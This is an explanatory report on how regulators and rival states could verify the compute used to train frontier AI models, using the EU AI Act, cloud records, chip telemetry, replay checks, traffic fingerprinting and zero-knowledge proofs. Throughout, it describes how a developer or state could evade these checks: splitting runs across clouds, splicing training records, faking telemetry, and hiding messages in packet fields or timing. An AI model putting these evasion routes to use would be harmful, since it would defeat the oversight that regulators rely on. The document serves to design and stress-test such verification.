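If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model is among the most advanced and so poses "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notification should state the compute to two significant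 figures and describe how the developer estimated it. Pellan's "5 × 10²⁵" would not be precise enough. The developer may choose its own method if it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

Developers allocate chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run starts. The figure in a notification may therefore be a forecast, with no usage records yet to check it against. The regulator needs a second declaration after training ends.

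A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must normally document their computing resources and energy consumption and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since the Commission published these exactly a year earlier. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before that date (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

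The unit may soon have too many models to examine. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, had already recommended raising it to 10²⁶.

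California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million must disclose how they govern their AI work, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold, and Pellan-3 falls outside both laws.

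None of these laws appears to require a digital signature on a compute figure or outside confirmation of it, and SB 53 doesn't seem to require developers to state the figure at all. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a developer that needs to notify the Commission contacts the AI Office by e-mail.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

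The first estimate uses the size of the model and its training data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process a token (a word or part of a word), the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those.

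Suppose that Pellan-3 has 400 billion parameters and that its main training run used 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second estimate uses the hardware:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. They spend the rest of the time waiting for data or for each other, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the usual range. Suppose that Pellan's main run took 65 days, or 5,616,000 seconds, on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and a utilisation of 40%:

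16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5,616,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 25 million chip-hours. Pellan used the other 24 days of its rental for later stages of training and related work, which brings the total to 4.9 × 10²⁵.

The simple formula can be quite accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, and give a gap of more than tenfold as an example of an implausible difference. That limit seems too lenient, because a developer could understate its compute fourfold and stay well below it.

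Compute estimates based on chip-hours can be misleading, as one of the European Commission's own examples shows. The Commission estimates that a model with 1 billion parameters took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 370,000 chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the first formula, that would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in its list. Either utilisation was much lower than 50% or the chips were also used for other work.

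### A second signature from the cloud company

Suppose Pellan falsely declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main run to stay below the EU's threshold. It can make both estimates agree by claiming that the model has 100 billion parameters and that training took 16 days. Because Pellan supplies every input, comparing the two estimates would not expose the false declaration.

Ostrow can sign a statement of the chip-hours it billed to Pellan. The regulator can then compare the two documents:

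1. It verifies both signatures and checks that the documents refer to the same customer, machines and dates.
2. It multiplies Ostrow's 25 million chip-hours by the peak speed. The chips could have performed at most 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. It applies the usual range of utilisation, which gives between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 5.4 × 10²⁵.
4. It compares this with the declaration. At 40% utilisation, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would explain only a quarter of the hours. To explain all of them, utilisation would have to be 10%.
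5. It asks Pellan what the chips were doing for the other 19 million hours.

Pellan might reply that the chips were used to answer customers' requests. Ostrow can't see the computation, but it knows how it connected the machines. Thousands of chips on a fast shared network for two months suggest a large training run. Ostrow may also have records of traffic between the machines.

For an honest declaration, Ostrow would sign the total hours and Pellan would sign a breakdown by purpose:

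| Purpose, according to Pellan | Days | Chip-hours (millions) | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 65 | 25.0 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 12 | 4.6 | 0.66 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating synthetic data | 6 | 2.3 | 0.33 × 10²⁵ |
| Failed runs | 6 | 2.3 | 0.33 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 89 | 34.2 | 4.9 × 10²⁵ |

If Ostrow's statement also comes to 34.2 million chip-hours, Pellan hasn't left out any of the time it rented from Ostrow. Pellan could still have labelled part of the main run as "failed runs", because that wouldn't change the total.

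An auditor can also check the declaration against the electricity supplier's records. If each chip and its share of the cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, 34.2 million chip-hours would use about 48 gigawatt-hours. The comparison works best if Pellan is the only customer on the site.

### How the comparison can fail

Many large developers own data centres. If Pellan did, it would sign for both the chip-hours and what they were used for. Erben and colleagues note that cloud records are also less useful when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. A chip maker's delivery records would still give an upper limit, but a loose one, since 16,000 chips provide 140 million chip-hours a year.

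Pellan could also use several clouds. Suppose it trained for about 16 days on each of four clouds, moving the partly trained model each time. Each cloud company could truthfully sign a statement for 6.2 million chip-hours, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pellan could then show the regulator only one of the four statements, which would match its false declaration. To catch this, the regulator would have to ask every large cloud company about Pellan, and even then it would miss any data centre it didn't know about.

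Resale can hide the customer's name. If Ostrow rents its chips to a broker and the broker rents them to Pellan, Ostrow's records show only the broker. The regulator then also needs a signed statement from the broker. Ostrow's and the broker's statements should both list the machines' serial numbers, so that nobody counts the same hours twice.

Ostrow might also lie for Pellan, a large customer. But hiding 19 million chip-hours at $2 each would mean hiding about $37 million of sales. The regulator should ask for invoices and proof of payment, which the two companies' financial auditors may also have examined.

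Even when everyone is honest, chip-hours alone may not show whether training exceeded the EU's compute threshold, because utilisation is uncertain. For chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, more than 13.9 million chip-hours of training would exceed the threshold even at 20% utilisation, while fewer than 4.6 million would stay below it even at 60%. Between those figures, the regulator needs evidence of the actual utilisation. The total also depends on the type of arithmetic, because chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the faster speed when different kinds of work share the same chips, which may overstate the total.

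Because the permitted error is 30%, a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith may also have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵. A verifier should therefore look closely at any declaration between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and the threshold.

### Why two honest signers can report different totals

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, but people disagree about what that includes. The European Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues count computation that directly updates the model's parameters or depends on the model's state during training.

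| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Experiments with discarded results | Exclude | Exclude |
| Generating synthetic data | Count if the data isn't public, including discarded samples | Exclude if other models could reuse the data |
| Training the larger "teacher" model in distillation | Exclude | Exclude, but count running the teacher for the new model |
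| Training a separate model to score answers | Exclude | Exclude, unless the two models train each other |
| Evaluations and safety tests | Exclude | Exclude if the results don't feed into training |

Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Under either set of rules, a developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train the teacher and leave that compute out of the smaller model's total. The teacher would need its own declaration, though, if the developer sold it in the EU.

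The two approaches give different totals for Pellan-3. The main run, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning come to 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would be the total under Erben and colleagues' rules if the synthetic data was reusable. If that data was also private, the Commission's guidelines would add the compute used to generate it, for a total of 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A calculation based on Ostrow's hours would include the failed runs and give 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

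All three totals exceed the EU's threshold, so the choice of rules wouldn't affect Pellan's duties. But for a project with the same mix of work and 22% of the compute, the totals would be 9.4 × 10²⁴, 1.01 × 10²⁵ and 1.08 × 10²⁵. Only the first is below the threshold, so two honest signers could disagree about whether the developer must notify the Commission.

Merged models can produce much larger differences. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, the sum is 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest model, which gives 10²⁵, but acknowledge that developers could exploit this to hide compute. Their annex, however, adds up the compute of some kinds of merged models.

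Reinforcement learning complicates the first formula. The model may write many attempts at a problem, and developers may train it on only some of them. Counting only the training tokens misses the compute used to write the rest, whereas chip-hours include it. This stage can use a lot of compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute for the R1 model on work after the main run.

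Other companies may also depend on Pellan's figure. If a bank fine-tunes Pellan-3, the European Commission treats the bank as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the bank can't find out or estimate Pellan's total, the limit falls to a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. The bank would therefore benefit if Pellan overstated its compute.

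A declaration should name the accounting rules it follows and list the excluded work with its chip-hours. A verifier using different rules could then recalculate the total.

### Readings from the chips

Telemetry, the readings that chips produce about their own operation, could help check both utilisation and purpose. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use, once a second and built software that used them to recognise training. The software was right 98.2% of the time across different hardware when operators weren't trying to evade detection.

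That would still produce false alarms. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 jobs in a data centre are training, and the software misclassifies 1.8% of training jobs and 1.8% of other jobs. It would correctly flag about 49 training jobs and wrongly flag about 17 others, so roughly a quarter of its alarms would be false.

Deception is a bigger problem. The operator controls the software that reports the readings, so Ostrow could edit them or replay readings from an earlier job. Chip makers could add a protected channel that signs the readings inside the chip. Sensors outside the chip could also pick up its electromagnetic emissions, which are harder to fake, although an operator might disguise them by changing how the job runs.

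A proposal from this year would begin with publicly funded computing centres, which would publish their readings along with a record of what each job was. Researchers could use the data to test their methods on large clusters. The developers with the most to hide wouldn't volunteer, so the published data would help develop the checks but wouldn't catch false declarations.

### What the records could give away

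Developers may treat the size of a model and its training data as trade secrets. If Pellan publishes its compute and parameter count, a competitor can use the first formula to calculate how many training tokens Pellan used. Chip-hours are less revealing, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware estimate for regulation. Telemetry can reveal more, and researchers have used electromagnetic emissions to reconstruct the design of a model.

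Cloud companies also object because they promise their customers confidentiality. Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand their records, and about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could ask their cloud companies for the data and submit it voluntarily. Pellan could then agree to the disclosure in advance, and the regulator could refuse to rely on a declaration made without that disclosure.

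Ostrow's statement could give just the customer's name, the type and number of chips, the dates, the total hours and a hash of the detailed logs, which Ostrow could keep in case of a dispute. The regulator could use this statement to check Pellan's total, but someone the regulator trusts would have to read the logs to check what the hours were used for.

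## Can rival parties verify compute use without trusting each other's hardware?

Comparing Pellan's declaration with Ostrow's records works only if Ostrow is honest or would lose something by lying. Suppose instead that the two countries are rivals and have signed a treaty limiting large training runs. The first country's government might want Pellan to break the limit in secret, and it could order Ostrow, the chip maker and the electricity supplier to sign false records. The regulator, which now acts for the second country, can't rely on any signature from the first country. The first country is suspicious too, because equipment the regulator installs to check compliance could also be used to steal Pellan's model.

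Baker and colleagues consider this case for work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They split both the checking of declared work and the search for undeclared work into two parts, so the regulator has to establish four things:

1. The declared work took place as described.
2. The declared work followed the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no undeclared data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used to break the rules.

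A party cheating on the treaty needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If the regulator has a 99% chance of catching each of the first three kinds of violation but a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, its chance of catching the cheat is about 30%.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, each could cover all four tasks, so the whole system need not fail if one layer does.

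| Layer | What it could catch | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | False records of the code, data and model a chip used | Some versions are common, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors, combined with re-running | Results that nobody can reproduce; power use that the declared work doesn't explain | Several technical problems are unsolved |
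| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of any violation | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including a hidden site | Already exists; other countries can't easily check the findings |

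The first layer relies on hardware attestation. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The layers that rely on people are much cheaper. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. But a careful government would involve only a few vetted people, and with 20 people that chance falls to 18%. It will fall further if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

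Baker and colleagues conclude that the layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that the technical layers will probably remain evadable until research advances substantially. Their 2025 paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer-reviewed.

### Re-running random parts of a training run

The regulator can check that declared training took place by repeating small parts of it:

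1. Pellan saves a snapshot of the model's weights at regular intervals during training. It sends the regulator a hash of each snapshot, along with hashes of the code and data, and keeps the files.
2. Once Pellan has committed itself to these hashes, the regulator picks pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random.
3. Pellan loads the earlier snapshot of each pair, with the code and data for that segment, onto a computer cluster that both sides trust.
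4. The cluster repeats the training for that segment and compares the result with the later snapshot.

If 1% of the segments are false, the regulator has about a 95% chance of catching at least one with 300 random checks (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that the number of checks doesn't depend on the amount of computing. A run ten times as long still needs only 300. But if 0.1% of segments are false, 300 checks catch one only 26% of the time, and the regulator needs about 3,000 to reach 95%.

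These odds hold only if Pellan can't predict the regulator's choices and every false segment fails when repeated. If the test detects only half of the false segments, the 95% chance falls to 78%. True segments must also pass. If hardware faults make one in 1,000 fail, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya warns that a treaty would soon collapse if its members treated every technical fault as cheating, but that accepting every fault as an accident would make cheating safer. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

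Rounding differences make it difficult to repeat a computation exactly, but Cankaya argues that Pellan can solve this by recording the type of chip, the software, how it divided the work between chips and the number of items processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated this by reproducing the answers of a model with 4 billion parameters, which is much easier than reproducing the training of a model like Pellan-3.

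Pellan could also falsify only a very small number of segments. It might join the beginning of one training run to the end of another, so that the only false segment is at the join. In a record of 10,000 segments, 300 random checks would have a 3% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as checks for sudden jumps in the weights.

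A more devious method is to write "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data file. The run would replay perfectly, although the model learned nothing during it. To prevent this, the regulator could require that the starting weights and the order of the training data be random and not chosen by Pellan. It could also test whether each snapshot has memorised the data the model has just seen. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. A random data order also doesn't work when the model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

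The regulator cannot detect undeclared machines through replay, even if the replay is perfect. If Pellan trained a second model in another building and sent no hashes, all 300 checks of the first model would still pass.

The trusted cluster in step 3 is also a problem. Baker and colleagues suggest that the regulator supply and guard the computers while the first country controls the room around them, inspects everyone who leaves and limits what information can get out. The room might need metal shielding to block radio signals. The regulator would then receive little more than a pass or fail result, and Pellan's weights would stay inside the room.

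### Measuring what the chips do

To show that Pellan's declared data centre did no other large-scale work, the regulator has to account for the chips' remaining time. In *compute accounting*, the regulator uses its own sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, to estimate how much computing they did, then compares the estimate with the declared work. Hidden work should make the declared work look unusually slow, or make the chips use more power than the declared work requires.

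Utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, and power draw isn't a simple guide to it. Pellan could also pad its code with pointless operations, or declare the same job twice, to explain time it spent on something else. If the regulator could account for Pellan's 34.2 million chip-hours only to within 20%, the unexplained part would be enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP of secret training, which is the EU's threshold.

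Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) is a proposal to put a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chips, so that the evidence doesn't come from the chips. Early versions emphasised sealed servers that would block forbidden work. Later research has given more attention to network taps, which read the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. Both sides would inspect the design of the device.

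The best place for a tap is between individual chips, but the equipment there is often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Taps further away capture less. The device also needs unencrypted traffic or the decryption keys. If it can switch chips off, a rival might use it for sabotage, so its designers have proposed requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Funders granted $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024, but FlexHEG was still a proposal when Baker and colleagues wrote about it in 2025.

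### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

Another approach is to monitor the cables connecting the data centre to the outside world instead of the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway device that hashes all traffic in both directions. The regulator gets only the hashes, while Pellan keeps the traffic and must produce any part the regulator later selects, so that a secure facility can check whether the declared work explains it.

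The gateway must also stop Pellan from sending out results by hidden routes. For example, Pellan could encode a message in the fields of a network packet whose values the sender can choose, such as sequence numbers. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together, so that neither controls the values. It also changes the timing of packets, since the gaps between them could carry a message too.

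The first country needs to know that the regulator's device isn't leaking Pellan's secrets. A passive glass splitter copies the light in the outgoing cable, so Pellan can see exactly what the regulator receives. Pellan calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that they match. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, but both have to trust the splitter, which they can examine under a microscope.

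The gateway is meant to stop the results of forbidden work from leaving the data centre unnoticed, but it doesn't stop the work itself. It works only if guards also prevent anyone from carrying the results out on a disk. Users' prompts are another gap, because people can write whatever they like, including hidden messages. The gateway is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

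### Three computers that check one another

The MIRI paper combines such taps with a way to examine the traffic afterwards. It recommends that rivals stop trying to build advanced chips that both trust. Researchers have shown that changing the chemical treatment of a chip's silicon can sabotage it without altering its layout, and this is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

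At least three small clusters would sit in a sealed area inside Ostrow's data centre. The first country would trust one, the regulator another and a third party another. Each cluster would receive the same sample of Pellan's traffic through glass splitters, check it against the hashes signed by the taps and repeat the computation. A verdict would leave the area only if all the clusters agreed.

Repeating a large model's work requires fast, complicated chips, which are the hardest to secure. Each cluster would therefore give the calculation to an untrusted chip without including the answer Pellan had claimed, and a much simpler trusted device would compare the two answers. A sabotaged chip couldn't return the answer Pellan needed, because it wouldn't have access to that answer.

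The regulator's cluster could still leak information through deliberate disagreements, each of which can carry one bit. One bit is very little compared with a model's weights, but Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults, beyond which they would investigate.

The regulator can also test whether a machine is using memory for hidden work. It fills the memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces. A machine that had kept some memory free would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Local memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds, while another server takes one or two microseconds. Nobody appears to have shown yet that a device on the network can reliably detect this difference.

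Cankaya presents all this as a draft for others to criticise and describes its account of possible attacks as underdeveloped. Cankaya is also the lead author of the fingerprinting paper, so the draft isn't independent support for that design.

### Proving the training without showing it

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a sealed room, because the regulator would never handle Pellan's data at all. The obstacle has been cost. In 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would take around 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), argue that sampling can bring the extra cost for the developer down to a few per cent. Their procedure would work like this for Pellan:

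1. Before training, Pellan publishes a hash that fixes its training procedure, starting weights, data and promised limit on compute.
2. At every step of training, Pellan's chips hash selected intermediate results and add the hashes to a public chain. The regulator's network taps hash the traffic between servers.
3. The regulator signs the latest part of the chain so that Pellan can't change it, and then selects steps and individual numbers at random.
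4. Pellan repeats the selected calculations on its own chips. It produces a proof that they match the published hashes and followed the declared procedure.

The regulator checks a proof of about 200 kilobytes without seeing the model. The proof would cover the floating-point arithmetic that the chips performed, whereas FlashProve and Sable avoid floating-point arithmetic by converting models to whole numbers.

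Most of the overhead figures are estimates, but the researchers measured the slowdown from making training exactly repeatable, using a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 GPUs. It was 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for sequences of 8,192. They didn't measure it with *tensor parallelism*, a common way of splitting each layer of a large model between chips. In separate tests, the repeatable settings cut the speed of the communication that tensor parallelism requires by 64–89%.

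For a $100 million training run, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total verification cost of $2–10 million. Only $326,000 of this is for proofs requested during training, enough for ten complete steps out of 100,000 and many smaller checks. If 1% of steps were false, ten random steps would have a less than 10% chance of including a false one. The smaller checks would help, but each examines only a fraction of a step. Proving 500 complete steps would raise the chance to 99%, but would cost about $7 million and could push the total well above 10% of the training budget. The claim of a few per cent therefore depends heavily on how much the regulator wants to check.

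Checking a limit on compute should be much cheaper, at roughly $15,000–25,000. If Pellan trained on twice as much data as it had declared, half of its steps would use data missing from the original commitment, and seven random checks would find at least one such step 99% of the time. If it trained for more steps than it declared, the taps would count too many exchanges between servers.

The paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of *backpropagation*, the calculation of how to adjust the weights, which nobody has yet done for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. If this turns out to be infeasible, the protocol will need a redesign. The researchers also need a reliable way to match the traffic on a cable with the numbers in the model, and a faster way to make training repeatable.

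Hardware faults are another open problem, because a cheat could try to pass off deliberate changes as accidental errors. Chips silently corrupt data about once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours, so Pellan's 34.2 million chip-hours would produce about 340 to 3,400 such errors.

The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many leading models rely on at least one of these. The title's claim that this "is possible" therefore seems premature, although the paper gives good reasons to think the older cost estimates were too pessimistic.

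| Proposal | Who makes the evidence | Who vouches for it | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | A device next to the AI chips | The device, whose design both sides have inspected | A proposal, as of 2025 |
| Cluster fingerprinting | The regulator's gateway | The gateway; the developer checks every hash | A design |
| MIRI system | Network taps and three or more clusters | The taps sign the hashes; the clusters must agree on the verdict | A design; exact replay tested on a small model |
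| Zero-knowledge training | The developer's chips and the regulator's taps | The regulator signs the frozen record; the developer proves the samples | Repeatable training measured; proof costs estimated |

### Finding machines that nobody declared

Sampling declared work can't reveal hidden data centres, so the regulator also has to track chips. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly selected chips, from manufacture to destruction.

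Inspectors have a good chance of detecting secretly moved chips if the list of chips is complete. Suppose 4 million chips are on the list and Pellan has secretly moved 16,000 of them, or 0.4%. Inspectors who asked to see about 750 chips chosen at random would have a 95% chance of selecting at least one that was missing. But a government with its own chip factory could leave chips off the list, so inspectors would also have to monitor production. Chips sold before the treaty would be difficult to trace.

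Satellite images, construction records and suppliers' accounts can also reveal a data centre, but a state could build one underground or train a model across many small sites. Either approach would require more builders, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might reveal the project. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies therefore matter most for finding hidden compute, where mathematics helps least.

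Baker and colleagues don't expect these verification methods to work indefinitely, because a violation will need less hardware and become easier to hide as chips and training methods improve. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences.

### Is it enough to detect tampering?

*Tamper-proof* equipment prevents interference, while *tamper-evident* equipment only leaves traces of it that an inspector can find. Nuclear inspection relies heavily on tamper-evident equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, uses tamper-evident cameras and checks them on site.

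Cankaya argues that detection is enough against a state that wants to cheat in secret. Such a state has to evade every check every time, and it will be deterred if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what it expects to gain. If the penalty is four times the expected gain, a detection rate above 25% should be enough. However, this assumes that the other side will impose the penalty.

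The argument for tamper-proof equipment is that detection may come too late. A finished model is easy to copy, so finding a broken seal three months after a training run wouldn't undo the violation. Chips that blocked forbidden work would prevent the violation, even in a data centre that inspectors never found. But tamper-proofing faces major technical problems, and Cankaya doubts that anyone can soon make unguarded hardware safe from a highly capable state. Such a state could practise its attacks on copies of the equipment. For now, tamper-evident equipment looks more realistic, though it would need guards and inspections much more often than once per training run.

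The nuclear comparison also shows the limits of inspection. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work. Arms-control researchers have built devices that analyse a warhead and show inspectors only a yes or no. Those devices perform one fixed measurement, whereas the computers in the MIRI design would have to run whatever program the inspectors needed. Countries also sometimes sign treaties without any verification, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975.

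The proposed timetables differ widely. Cankaya's design goal is a system that governments could install within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 36 months for a deployable proof of concept, which would mean mid-2029, and six to ten years for specially designed verification chips. They expect an open design such as FlexHEG to take even longer, because countries would have to agree on the hardware first. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects, then attacks by expert teams, and finally mass production. A treaty signed before that work is finished would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.
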